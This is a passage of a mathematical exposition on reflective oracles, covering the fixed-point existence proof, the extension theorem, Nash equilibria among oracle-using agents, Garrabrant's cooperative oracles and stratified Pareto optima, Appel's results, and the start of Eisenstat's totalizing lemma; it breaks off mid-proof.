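The liar machine M calls the oracle on (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be query(M, 1/2) and e be eval(M), and suppose that eval already has the correct values, 1 and 0, for the two states in which M halts. The rule for an oracle call then gives e′ = 1 − x, and the only fixed point is again x = e = 1/2.

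Applying f repeatedly does not lead to this fixed point. If x and e both start at 0, the pair (x, e) moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), and then back to (0, 0). The proof therefore can't build an oracle by repeatedly correcting a guess, and it needs a theorem that guarantees a fixed point exists without finding one.

### Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions

Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*, states the theorem in its modern form.

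**Theorem (Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg).** Let S be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. Let f be a correspondence from S to itself with a closed graph and non-empty convex values. Then some point x of S belongs to f(x).

A topological vector space is a space whose points can be added together and multiplied by numbers, with both operations continuous. It is Hausdorff if any two different points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, so that a sequence cannot converge to both. It is locally convex if every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point.

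The oracle space lies inside the space of all infinite lists of real numbers, which meets these requirements under the product topology. A basic neighbourhood of a list restricts finitely many entries to small intervals and leaves the others free, so it is convex. Two different lists differ in at least one entry, and small enough intervals around their values for that entry give the lists disjoint neighbourhoods.

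Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, derives the infinite-dimensional theorem from Kakutani's original. His argument first finds approximate fixed points in finite-dimensional sets, then takes a limit:

1. Choose a small, closed, convex neighbourhood V of zero, symmetric about zero, to act as a tolerance. Because S is compact, it contains a finite set of points such that every point of S lies within V of at least one of them.
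2. Let S(V) be the set of all mixtures of these finitely many points. This set is convex, compact and finite-dimensional.
3. For each x in S(V), collect the points of S(V) that lie within V of some member of f(x). This collection is never empty, since each member of f(x) lies within V of one of the chosen points. It is convex because f(x), V and S(V) are all convex.
4. The new correspondence also has a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem applies. It gives a point of S(V) that lies within V of one of its own responses under f.
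5. Let V shrink toward zero. By compactness, these approximate fixed points accumulate at some point x of S, and the closed graph of f guarantees that x belongs to f(x).

For oracles, an approximate fixed point is a candidate that nearly matches one of its own responses on a finite list of entries. As V shrinks, every entry eventually joins the list and the permitted error falls to zero.

The theorem has to allow for several responses because the oracle compares probabilities with exact thresholds. If calling the oracle on M instead returned a random sample that was 1 with probability eval(M), the query function would be unnecessary and f could be an ordinary continuous function. Andrey Tychonoff's extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinite dimensions would then be enough, and Glicksberg notes that his own theorem includes it. But an agent with this weaker oracle would have to estimate from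 a finite number of samples which of two actions is better, and it would sometimes choose the worse one. An oracle that always identifies the better action has to switch its answer abruptly when the other action becomes better, and a continuous function can't do this.

### Checking the conditions

The oracle space is not empty, since it contains the list of zeros. Every candidate has at least one response because each rule determines one entry of the response using only the entries of the original candidate, so the rules cannot conflict. At a tie, 0 is an acceptable choice. Each formula for eval′ gives a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so its result is also in that range. With more than two output symbols, we must also check that the forecasts for each machine add up to 1.

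**Convexity.** The oracle space is convex because a mixture of two lists with entries between 0 and 1 is another such list. The set of responses to a given candidate is also convex. Each entry in a response either has a single permitted value or can take any value from 0 to 1, so a mixture of two responses is also a response. As with the liar machine, the convexity of this second set depends on the oracle's freedom to randomize at a tie.

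The oracle space is a product of copies of the unit interval, which is compact. Tychonoff proved that any product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology, so the oracle space is compact too.

There is also a direct argument, because each candidate oracle has countably many entries. Given any sequence of candidates, we choose a subsequence along which the first entry converges, then a subsequence of that one along which the second entry also converges, and continue in this way. We then form a diagonal sequence from the first candidate of the first subsequence, the second candidate of the second, and so on. Along this sequence, every entry converges to a limit between 0 and 1.

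Leike and colleagues describe the existence proof as non-constructive and say that it uses the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. Tychonoff's theorem needs this axiom for arbitrary products, but not for a countable product of unit intervals. The diagonal argument can avoid arbitrary selections by always choosing the lowest value that the entry comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The proof is still non-constructive because it gives no procedure for computing the limits.

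To show that the graph is closed, suppose that the candidates (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval), and that each has an acceptable response (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ), with these responses converging to (query′, eval′). We must show that (query′, eval′) is an acceptable response to (query, eval). Convergence is pointwise, so it is enough to check one entry at a time.

Each formula for eval′ combines at most three entries of the original candidate by addition and multiplication. For an oracle call, these are q, eval(N₀) and eval(N₁). All three converge, so the formula's value converges too, and the equation still holds in the limit. If M halts with an output other than 0 or 1, any value is acceptable.

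If eval(M) > p, then evalₙ(M) also exceeds p from some n onward, because it converges to eval(M). From that n onward, query′ₙ(M, p) = 1, so the limit query′(M, p) is 1, as the rule requires. If eval(M) < p, the same argument gives 0. If eval(M) = p, any limit is acceptable.

The theorem therefore applies, and f has a fixed point.

### What countability contributes

The closed-graph check uses sequences, but in some spaces a set can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members without being closed. An example in a product of uncountably many unit intervals is the set of lists with only countably many non-zero entries. The limit of any convergent sequence of these lists is also in the set. The list of all ones is not in the set, but every neighbourhood of it contains a member, because a neighbourhood restricts only finitely many entries and a list can have ones there and zeros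 elsewhere.

Sequences are enough in a metrizable space, meaning one whose topology comes from a distance. The oracle space is metrizable because it has countably many entries, and the weighted sum with factors 2⁻ⁱ gives a suitable distance. Cole Wyeth raises this point in a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles*, which uses the same method of proof. One common version of the theorem requires f to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that f(y) lies inside any given open set around f(x) once y is close enough to x. Wyeth argues that the proof must establish metrizability before replacing this requirement with a closed graph. Wyeth and colleagues later added this step. Their n-th neighbourhood of zero restricts the first n entries to within 1/n of zero and leaves the others free. These neighbourhoods form a countable local base, which is enough to make the space metrizable.

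Glicksberg's version of the theorem does not need this step. It holds in any locally convex Hausdorff space, assumes that the graph is closed, and uses nets, which generalize sequences and can be used to test whether a set is closed in any topological space. The entry-by-entry argument that the graph is closed works unchanged for nets. Countability therefore makes the proof easier to write, but the fixed point exists without it.

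### From the fixed point to an oracle

At a fixed point, (query, eval) is one of its own responses, so every rule holds with the primes removed. Let O be the oracle that answers 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). It remains to show that the forecasts in eval are consistent with what the machines do when they run with O.

**Lemma.** For every machine M run with O, P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0).

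*Proof.* Let a(M, T) be the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and b(M, T) the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. The claim is that, for every M and T,

a(M, T) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − b(M, T).

For T = 0, both a and b are 0, so the claim is only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose the claim holds for T and all machines, and consider T + 1 steps of M.

- If M takes an ordinary step to N, then a(M, T + 1) = a(N, T) and b(M, T + 1) = b(N, T). Since eval(M) = eval(N), the bounds for N are also bounds for M.
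- If M flips a coin, then a(M, T + 1), b(M, T + 1) and eval(M) are all averages over N and N′ with the same weights, r and 1 − r. Averaging the bounds for N and N′ gives the bounds for M.
- If M calls the oracle on (K, p), the answer is 1 with probability q = query(K, p). The same averaging works with N₀ and N₁, using the weights 1 − q and q. Separate oracle calls are independent, so this answer has no influence on later answers, and the bounds for N₀ and N₁ still apply.
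- If M halts with output 1, then a = 1, b = 0 and eval(M) = 1. If it halts with output 0, then a = 0, b = 1 and eval(M) = 0. If it halts with some other output, a and b are both 0, and any value of eval(M) fits.

The claim therefore holds for every T. As T grows, a(M, T) rises to P(M = 1) and b(M, T) rises to P(M = 0), which gives the lemma. ∎

Fallenstein and colleagues describe the upper bound as the probability that M returns something other than 0 within T steps. For the induction to work, that probability has to include runs that have not finished after T steps, because otherwise the upper bound at T = 0 would be 0.

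**Theorem.** A reflective oracle exists.

*Proof.* If P(M = 1) > p, the lemma gives eval(M) > p, so query(M, p) = 1. If P(M ≠ 0) < p, the lemma gives eval(M) < p, so query(M, p) = 0. O therefore meets the amended conditions for every machine and every threshold. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, these are the same as the original conditions. ∎

For such a machine, the upper and lower bounds in the lemma are equal, so eval(M) equals P(M = 1). This holds even if the machine would run forever with a different oracle. The paper's version of the theorem is slightly stronger because it also allows chosen answers to stay fixed.

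The machine L shows what happens when the bounds differ. Let x be query(L, 1/2) again. If L gets the answer 0, it goes on to output 1, and if it gets the answer 1, it returns to its starting state. The fixed-point rule is therefore

eval(L) = (1 − x) · 1 + x · eval(L),

which simplifies to (1 − x)(1 − eval(L)) = 0. Either x or eval(L) must be 1. If eval(L) is 1, it is above the threshold 1/2, so x must be 1 anyway. With x = 1, the equation holds for any forecast, but the query rules allow the answer 1 only if eval(L) is at least 1/2. The forecast for L can therefore be any number from 1/2 to 1, while the true probability that L outputs 1 is 0.

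### One threshold for each machine

The amended conditions alone do not determine the oracle's answer when p lies between P(M = 1) and P(M ≠ 0). Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise loops forever. Then P(M = 1) = 0.3 and P(M ≠ 0) = 0.8. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.8, but between these values it could answer in any way. It could answer 0 at p = 0.4 and 1 at p = 0.6, even though no probability is both below 0.4 and above 0.6.

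The function eval rules out such answers. At a fixed point, the oracle answers 1 at every threshold below eval(M) and 0 at every threshold above it. It can randomize only at eval(M), and only if this number is rational, since every query uses a rational threshold. Kusum's definition of a reflective oracle requires a cutoff of this kind. Wyeth and colleagues call oracles with this property step reflective oracles, to distinguish them from those that meet Leike and colleagues' looser definition, which allows randomizing anywhere between the two bounds.

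In the example, let N be the state in which M enters its loop. The eval rules give eval(M) = 0.3 + 0.5 · eval(N). If N makes no oracle calls and just repeats itself, its rule is eval(N) = eval(N), which any number satisfies. If eval(N) = 0.4, for instance, then eval(M) = 0.5, and the oracle answers as it would for a machine that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.5.

The probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 form a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. The oracle's forecasts, 0.5 for each output, are a completion of that semimeasure, meaning a full probability distribution that also divides the probability of never halting between the outputs. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the completion depends on the machine as well as on its output probabilities. Two machines that loop forever can have different completions, because no rule requires their eval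 values to match.

One can prove that an oracle meeting only the amended conditions exists without using eval. One defines a correspondence on query alone by computing each machine's output probabilities under the given answers and applying the amended conditions to them. Since P(M = 1) is never greater than P(M ≠ 0), the conditions never require 0 and 1 at once. The responses again form a box, and the graph is closed because both inequalities remain true after small changes to the oracle. The fixed-point theorem then gives an oracle that meets the amended conditions, but it may answer inconsistently between the two bounds.

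This shorter proof would fail at L if it used the original conditions for all machines. For x below 1, the only response would be x′ = 1, while for x = 1 the only response would be x′ = 0. Each set of responses is a single point, so it is non-empty and convex. But as x approaches 1 from below, the pairs (x, x′) approach (1, 1), which is not in the graph. The closed graph is the only hypothesis that fails, and its failure is enough to leave no fixed point.

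### Mixtures of reflective oracles

The theorem requires the set of responses to each candidate to be convex, but the set of fixed points need not be convex. Two responses to the same candidate satisfy the same constraints, so any mixture of them does too. But two different fixed points are responses to different candidates, so their mixture need not be a response to itself. Similarly, most mixtures of the coordination game's three equilibria are not equilibria.

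Let C be the machine that queries the oracle on (C, 1/2) and outputs its answer. The probability x that the oracle answers 1 is consistent only when x is 0, 1/2 or 1, and each of these values occurs in some full reflective oracle. Mixing an oracle with x = 0 and one with x = 1 in the proportions 3 to 1 gives x = 1/4, which is not consistent.

An equal mixture gives x = 1/2, which is consistent for C but fails for other machines. Let D be a machine that calls the oracle on (C, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1. D outputs 1 with probability 0 under one of the original oracles and with probability 1 under the other, so the equal mixture has eval(D) = 1/2. But with independent calls, D would output 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The mixture also answers 1 to (D, 0.4) half the time, but a reflective oracle would always answer 0. If a single coin flip chose the oracle for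 every call, D would output 1 half the time, but its two calls would always give the same answer, and the proof of the lemma requires them to be independent.

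## From an equilibrium to an oracle that produces it

Agents who share a reflective oracle always play some Nash equilibrium. The converse, that every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, is not obvious, because an equilibrium of an n-player game with two actions per player specifies only n probabilities, while an oracle must answer infinitely many queries, including queries about the players themselves. The converse holds for the causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues whenever the payoffs do not depend on the oracle, but it sometimes fails for players who follow other rules.

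### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the existence theorem in a stronger form, which lets us choose some of the oracle's answers beforehand.

**Extension theorem.** For any oracle O and any set of queries R, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O.

*Proof.* Change one rule in the correspondence f that proves the existence theorem. For a query (M, p) outside R, the only acceptable value of query′(M, p) is now the probability that O answers 1. This is a single constant, so the set of responses is still non-empty and convex, and the graph is still closed. The fixed-point theorem therefore applies. The lemma that places eval(M) between P(M = 1) and P(M ≠ 0) also still holds, because its proof uses only the rules for eval. Together with the old rules for queries in R, it makes O′ reflective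 on R. ∎

The fixed answers do not have to be correct. If O answers 1 to a query outside R about a machine that always outputs 0, then O′ gives the same wrong answer. Its answers to the queries in R are correct for machines that use O′, with its wrong answers included.

Take a game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, and let F return the list of actions. Let (s₁, …, sₙ) be any Nash equilibrium of the game.

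1. Choose an oracle O that answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ, for each player i. Its other answers do not matter.
2. Let R contain every query except these n, and apply the extension theorem. The resulting oracle O′ is reflective on R and still answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ.
3. Each agent outputs the oracle's answer, so with O′ the agents play (s₁, …, sₙ). Because this profile is an equilibrium, the n-player theorem implies that O′ is also reflective on the n fixed queries.

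O′ is therefore reflective on all queries, and it makes the agents play the chosen equilibrium. The probabilities sᵢ may be irrational, since the theorem allows any real number as an answer probability.

The second step works for any numbers, but the third needs an equilibrium. In the coordination game, suppose we fix both answers at 0.3, which is not an equilibrium. The theorem still gives an oracle that predicts the agents correctly, answering 1 to (A₁, 0.2) and 0 to (A₁, 0.4), for example. But E₁ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, as often as player 2 does. A reflective oracle must therefore always answer 0 to (E₁, 1/2), and this one does so only 70% of the time.

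The argument also covers agents who compare more than two actions one at a time. List an agent's best actions against the equilibrium as a₁, …, aₘ, in the order in which the agent considers them, and let t(aⱼ) be the probability that the equilibrium gives to aⱼ. When the agent compares aⱼ with an earlier best action, let the oracle favour aⱼ with probability

t(aⱼ) / (t(a₁) + … + t(aⱼ)),

or with any probability if the denominator is 0. Where two actions have different payoffs, let the oracle favour the better one. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain of comparisons shows that the agent ends with aⱼ with probability t(aⱼ). For rock, paper, scissors, the formula gives the values 1/2 and 1/3 found earlier.

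### Payoffs that consult the oracle

The third step compares the profile with payoffs that we know before O′ exists. If F calls the oracle, using the extension theorem to fill in the remaining answers may change those payoffs.

Suppose a single agent receives 1/2 for action 0. For action 1, it receives the oracle's answer to (C, 1/2), where C is the machine that outputs the oracle's answer to this same query. The probability x that this answer is 1 can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Suppose we start with an oracle where x = 1, so that action 1 is best, and fix only the answer that makes the agent choose action 1. The extension theorem may then give an oracle where x = 0. The agent still chooses action 1, but it now receives 0 instead of the 1/2 it would get from action 0.

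Fixing the answer to (C, 1/2) as well prevents this. Fallenstein and colleagues call a set of queries closed if the machines in it call the oracle only on queries in the same set. The extension theorem has a useful consequence for closed sets.

**Corollary.** If Q is a closed set of queries and O is reflective on Q, then some oracle O′ is reflective on all queries and agrees with O on Q.

*Proof.* Apply the extension theorem to the queries outside Q. The machines in Q receive only answers from Q, which have not changed, so they output 0 and 1 with the same probabilities as before. The answers that were correct for O are therefore still correct for O′. ∎

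When F makes no oracle calls, the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) form a closed set, and the corollary gives the equilibrium result directly. When F makes calls, the closed set must also contain every query that could affect the payoffs, and we must find consistent answers to those queries together with the players' strategies. If F can query any machine, the closed set contains every query, so the corollary is still true but useless because it starts from a complete reflective oracle.

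### Players who follow other rules

Causal agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma whichever reflective oracle they have. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed a way to get better outcomes from players that follow other rules, in joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. If each of two players matches the other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability is consistent, so different reflective oracles lead to different amounts of cooperation. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle selected so that the outcome is, roughly, Pareto optimal among the consistent ones. It must still forecast every program correctly, so the selection is limited to fixed points that the programs already allow.

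The series starts in strategy space, where it describes player i by a correspondence fᵢ that assigns to each strategy profile a set of mixed strategies player i would accept as a response. *Distributed Cooperation*, a later forum post on the same subject, calls fᵢ a Kakutani strategy if it has a closed graph and non-empty, convex values. The best-response correspondence is one example. If every player has a Kakutani strategy, Kakutani's theorem gives at least one profile r in which each player's strategy rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r).

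The second post in *Cooperative Oracles* interprets these correspondences as standards of fairness. A player's fair set contains the profiles in which the player's own strategy is an acceptable response, and the player does not feel exploited at any of them. In the post's prisoner's dilemma, p and q are the players' probabilities of cooperating, and their utilities are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q.

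If each player refuses to get less than the other, the fair sets are p ≤ q for player 1 and q ≤ p for player 2. The continuous response min(p, q) gives the first set, because it equals p exactly when p ≤ q. The profiles that both players accept are those with p = q. Each player gets utility p in these profiles, so the Pareto optimum among these is full cooperation.

Players can disagree about fairness and still cooperate to some extent. In another of the post's examples, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give the demanding player 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which its own utility falls short of 1.1, the player insists that the other fall 0.1 short of 0.8. Player 1's condition is therefore

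U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 (1.1 − U₁),

and player 2's is the same with the roles exchanged. The best point that satisfies both is p = q = 23/30, where each player gets about 0.77. Their incompatible demands cost each of them about 0.23 compared with full cooperation, but do not cause cooperation to collapse.

A Pareto optimum exists in this setting because the set of mutually fair profiles is compact and the utilities are continuous. To find one, we can maximize player 1's utility over this set, then player 2's over the profiles that achieve that maximum, and so on.

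### Stratified Pareto optima

An oracle answers questions about every program, including programs that are not players in the game. Garrabrant points out that for every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function. If we counted the utilities of all these programs, no change could help one without hurting another, so every oracle would be Pareto optimal.

The third post in *Cooperative Oracles* illustrates this by adding a third player to the prisoner's dilemma, who has no actions and has utility U₃ = −U₁ − U₂. When p = q, this player's utility is −2p. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation now hurts the third player, so every profile with p = q is Pareto optimal.

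The post removes the spectator's influence by recording which players depend on which. Player i depends on player j if player i's utility or fair set refers to j's action, or if there is a chain of such references from i to j. Every player also depends on itself. A profile r′ is a stratified Pareto improvement over r for player i if

- player i's utility is higher at r′ than at r,
- no player that i depends on has lower utility at r′, and
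- every player who does not depend on i has the same strategy in both profiles.

A profile is a stratified Pareto optimum if no mutually fair profile is a stratified Pareto improvement over it for any player. The prisoners do not depend on the spectator, so the spectator's loss does not count against a move to full cooperation. The spectator cannot gain by undoing this move, because the third condition keeps the prisoners' strategies fixed. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum.

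Such an optimum always exists when there are finitely many players. To find one, we start with a group of players who depend only on one another, choose a profile that is Pareto optimal for them among the fair ones, and fix their strategies. We then repeat this with the next group until no players remain.

This procedure needs a first group, and an infinite chain of players may not have one. The post gives an example with a player i for every integer. Each player chooses a number rᵢ from 0 to 1 and wants it to be as large as possible. Player i must choose half of the previous player's number, unless that number is 0, when any choice is acceptable. A fair profile is therefore either all zeros, or zeros up to some player and then a sequence that halves at each step. Any such sequence could start one player earlier, with the value 1. This is a stratified Pareto improvement for the new first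 player, because that player does not depend on the later players who lose by it. So no stratified Pareto optimum exists.

The post therefore calls a profile an almost stratified Pareto optimum for a player if it is a pointwise limit of profiles that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. It proves that some mutually fair profile has this property for all players at once, even if there are infinitely many players. In the example, the profile of all zeros qualifies. Player i has no freedom to improve when the preceding player has a tiny non-zero number, and such profiles can be arbitrarily close to all zeros. The result is weak, since every player gets the lowest possible utility in the all-zeros profile. The post defends it because the players have only roughly continuous access to the state of the game, so an objection to a profile should still hold after small changes to that profile.

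A comment on the post raises a problem that arises even with three players. Suppose the spectator must award an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one of the prisoners and may choose which. Every player now depends on every other, and the game is still zero-sum, so every profile with p = q is again a stratified Pareto optimum. A negligible influence on the prisoners therefore restores the spectator's full veto. The reply agrees and says that the group had not found a way to measure how strongly one player depends on another.

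*Distributed Cooperation* looks for a procedure by which players could reach such an outcome. It divides strategy space into small cells and lets the players revise their Kakutani strategies in rounds, each time ruling out cells they rank low, until one cell remains. The proof compares utilities only at the cells' centres, and a comment shows that this can miss a large improvement. If two centres give three players the utilities (2, 2, 3) and (100, 100, 2.9999999), neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, but a point close to the second centre could give (100, 100, 3), which is a Pareto improvement on the first. The author then proposed to prove a weaker guarantee, that no available outcome is better for every player by more than a small margin.

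### From strategy space to oracle space

All of these results concern strategy profiles. The next post in Garrabrant's series was meant to connect them to reflective oracles, but he stopped the series because a co-author planned to write it up as a paper. He later directed readers to the work of Alex Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor.

Appel reported in 2018 that the existence proof also works on the space of oracles. The set of reflective oracles is compact because it is the set of fixed points of a correspondence with a closed graph on a compact space. Suppose each player's utility is the probability that some machine outputs 1, and that this machine halts with probability 1 under every oracle. Then the utility is a continuous function of the oracle. The same method of maximizing and taking limits can therefore select among oracles directly, and it gives a reflective oracle that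 is an almost stratified Pareto optimum for every player.

This does not yet connect the oracle to the profiles found in strategy space. The oracle is optimal compared with other reflective oracles, but if no reflective oracle produces a certain fair profile, that profile was never among the options. Appel's second theorem addresses this problem. It gives a reflective oracle for every fixed point in strategy space, under these assumptions:

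- There are finitely many players, each with finitely many possible outputs.
- The players have oracle access to one another and to no other players.
- Each player halts with probability 1 when given this access.
- Each player's strategy is a continuous function of everyone's output probabilities.

Appel announced this theorem without publishing the proof, but the corollary on closed sets gives a short proof for players with two actions. Let r be a fixed point, and suppose the players P₁, …, Pₙ query the oracle only about one another. Let the oracle answer the query (Pⱼ, p) with 1 if p is below rⱼ, 0 if p is above it, and either value if they are equal. By continuity, Pᵢ's output depends only on the forecasts, so the arbitrary answers at the thresholds don't affect it. Each Pᵢ therefore outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, as forecast. These answers are reflective on a closed set, so by the corollary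 they extend to a full reflective oracle.

The player who matches the opponent's probability of cooperating can be a program of this kind. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. The digits drawn so far confine u to an interval, and the program queries the oracle on whether the opponent's probability of cooperating exceeds each endpoint. If the answer at the upper endpoint is 1, the opponent's probability is at least u, and the program cooperates. If the answer at the lower endpoint is 0, the opponent's probability is at most u, and the program defects. Otherwise it draws another digit. The program halts with probability 1 and cooperates with the same probability as the opponent. When two such programs play each other, for every probability p, including 1, some reflective oracle makes both cooperate with probability p.

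Appel considers continuity by far the most unrealistic of the assumptions. A best response in matching pennies jumps at 1/2, but a continuous strategy can't jump, however quickly it changes. Appel's theorem therefore leaves out the causal agents that the extension theorem covers. Including them would require allowing a player a set of responses, as Kakutani's theorem does, and explaining how a program can have such a set. Appel considers two explanations. The same program might give different responses with different reflective oracles, or it might fail to halt, which leaves the oracle free to choose a forecast for it.

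### A player whose responses are not convex

Appel gives a two-player example in which the choice of oracle does not give a convex set. Player A flips a fair coin, so the oracle may answer 1 to the query (A, 1/2) with any probability x. Player B makes this query and plays move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0.

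The two calls are independent, so B plays the three moves with probabilities

(x², x(1 − x), 1 − x).

An oracle with x = 1/2 gives B the strategy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and an oracle with x = 1 gives (1, 0, 0). No value of x gives their midpoint, (0.625, 0.125, 0.25). B plays move 3 with probability 0.25 only if x = 0.75, but then B plays move 1 with probability 0.5625 instead of 0.625. B's possible responses therefore form a curve that is not a convex set.

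We could make B's set of responses convex by adding all mixtures of the strategies on the curve. Kakutani's theorem would then apply in strategy space, but some fixed points of the enlarged correspondence would be profiles that no reflective oracle produces. In one of these, A plays its fair coin and B plays (0.625, 0.125, 0.25).

The second post in *Cooperative Oracles* says one would expect agents with something like a reflective oracle to have convex response sets. Player B is a counterexample, so this expectation holds only for some programs.

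The example does not contradict the general existence proof, which requires convexity of a different set. Let B₁ be the machine that runs B and outputs 1 if B plays move 1, and 0 otherwise. Let N be the state of B₁ after the first answer of 1. For a given candidate oracle with query(A, 1/2) = x, the rules are

eval′(B₁) = x · eval(N) and eval′(N) = x.

The state after a first answer of 0 contributes nothing if its forecast is already correct. Here x and eval(N) belong to the candidate, so each rule gives a single number. If eval(A) = 1/2, query′(A, 1/2) can vary from 0 to 1, but this does not change eval′(B₁) or eval′(N), so the set of responses is still a box. The term x² appears only at a fixed point, where eval(N) = x and therefore eval(B₁) = x². Different values of x belong to different fixed points, and the theorem does not require the set of fixed points to be convex.

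### When the choice of oracle gives a convex set

If B calls the oracle once, stores the answer and uses it in place of the second call, it plays move 1 with probability x and move 3 with probability 1 − x. As x varies, these strategies fill the line segment from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0), which is convex. Any program that makes a single call on the threshold also has a convex set of strategies, because it mixes what it does after an answer of 1 and what it does after an answer of 0 in the proportions x and 1 − x. The causal agent A = O(E, 1/2) is the simplest case.

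Storing answers is not always enough when a program makes several different queries. Suppose a player asks about two fair coins, once each, and has four moves, one for each pair of answers. If the oracle answers 1 with probabilities x and y, the moves have probabilities xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y). One oracle makes the player choose the first move with certainty, and another makes it choose the last. No oracle makes the player choose each of these two moves half the time, because the two answers would each have to be 1 half the time and always agree, which independent answers cannot do.

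An agent that compares many actions one at a time avoids this problem because each comparison uses its own query, which depends on the current candidate. The oracle can set the probability at each branch separately, so the agent can play any mixture of its best actions. The equilibrium argument for more than two actions therefore works, even though the agent may make several queries at exact thresholds.

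Convexity can also come from a different kind of oracle, one whose answers can be correlated. *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* shows that the set of reflective oracle distributions is then convex. However, causal agents who use such a distribution play a correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

### When a player may never halt

Appel's other explanation can give a convex set, because the consistent forecasts for a program that may never halt can fill an interval.

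In matching pennies, player 1 can use this freedom by running a program H that searches for evidence that player 2 favours one side of the coin. For n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, H queries the oracle on whether player 2 plays heads with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/n, and plays heads if the answer is 1. It then repeats the query with the threshold 1/2 − 1/n, and plays tails if the answer is 0. If player 2's probability of heads differs from 1/2, H eventually gets a decisive answer and plays the best response. If the probability is exactly 1/2, H searches forever. The rules for eval then require only that each state of H have the same forecast as the next, so the forecast can be any number from 0 to 1, which is exactly the set of best responses at 1/2.

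Appel rejects this explanation as unrealistic. A player facing a fair coin ought to choose heads or tails, but H never chooses either. The oracle's forecast for H describes a move that H does not make, and a program that runs H to compute the payoffs would also never halt.

For two actions, however, one program can search while another plays. The player can be the sampling program described above, drawing its move from the oracle's forecast for H. It never runs H, and it halts with probability 1. Against a fair coin, it plays heads with the probability the oracle assigns to H, and every probability from 0 to 1 occurs for some reflective oracle. If player 2 uses the same design with the moves reversed, and each search program queries the oracle about the opposing sampler, the only consistent forecasts are 1/2 for both players. Appel's objection does not apply to the samplers because both halt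 and play the equilibrium.

This design needs further work when there are three or more actions. A search program that stops only when it finds a uniquely best action also runs forever when two actions tie for best and a third is worse. The oracle could then assign some of the missing probability to the third action, even though it is not a best response.

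## A complete list of the functions an oracle can compute

The sampler in matching pennies replaces a search program that may run forever. In 2017 Sam Eisenstat proved that every program has a replacement of this kind. A program with a reflective oracle can therefore list all the functions that programs with the same oracle compute. Ordinary programs cannot do this for the functions they compute.

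A function from the natural numbers to {0, 1} is total computable if some program halts on every input and returns the function's value. Suppose one program could list all such functions. Given i and n, it would always halt and return f(i)(n), the value of the i-th function at n. Then g(n) = 1 − f(n)(n) would also be total computable, so g would be f(i) for some i. At n = i this gives f(i)(i) = 1 − f(i)(i), which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so no such program exists.

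Listing all programs is easy, because each program is a finite text, but some programs on that list run forever on some inputs. The program for 1 − f(n)(n) runs forever at its own index. Kurt Gödel remarked in 1946 that "by a kind of miracle" the diagonal argument doesn't lead outside the notion of computability. It would if the list didn't include functions with missing values.

Kusum describes the same obstruction in the theory of prediction, where the objects to list are probability measures over infinite sequences of bits. The computable measures have no computable list, so the usual theory enlarges the class to semimeasures. But no program can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for this larger class. A deterministic oracle A doesn't help, because a program with A can't compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the class defined with A. The same problem recurs with a stronger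 oracle, as it does for players with halting oracles.

Filling in the missing values with guesses is not enough either. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* discusses an oracle for ordinary programs that return true or false or never halt. If the program returns an answer, the oracle must give the same answer, and otherwise it may give either. This oracle provides a list of total functions that includes every total computable one. But the program for 1 − f(n)(n) uses the oracle, so it isn't an ordinary program and need not be on the list. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that also guesses for programs that use it. The liar machine defeats this oracle because it always halts, so the oracle must match its answer.

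### The totalizing lemma

Eisenstat's list contains functions with random outputs. A function g from the natural numbers to [0, 1] is oracle-computable if some probabilistic oracle machine, on every input n, halts with probability 1 and outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. Let M₀, M₁, M₂, … be all the probabilistic oracle machines, and let Mᵢ(n) be the run of Mᵢ on input n. A query now includes the input, so (Mᵢ, n, p) is the question of whether Mᵢ(n) outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

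**Totalizing lemma.** An ordinary program can convert the code of any machine Mᵢ into the code of a machine Tᵢ with the following properties, for every reflective oracle and every input n:

- Tᵢ(n) halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1.
- Tᵢ(n) outputs 1 with at least the probability that Mᵢ(n) does, and outputs 0 with at least the probability that Mᵢ(n) does.

The machine Tᵢ keeps an interval, which starts as [0, 1], and repeats these steps:

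1. Query the oracle on (Mᵢ, n, r), where r is the midpoint of the interval.
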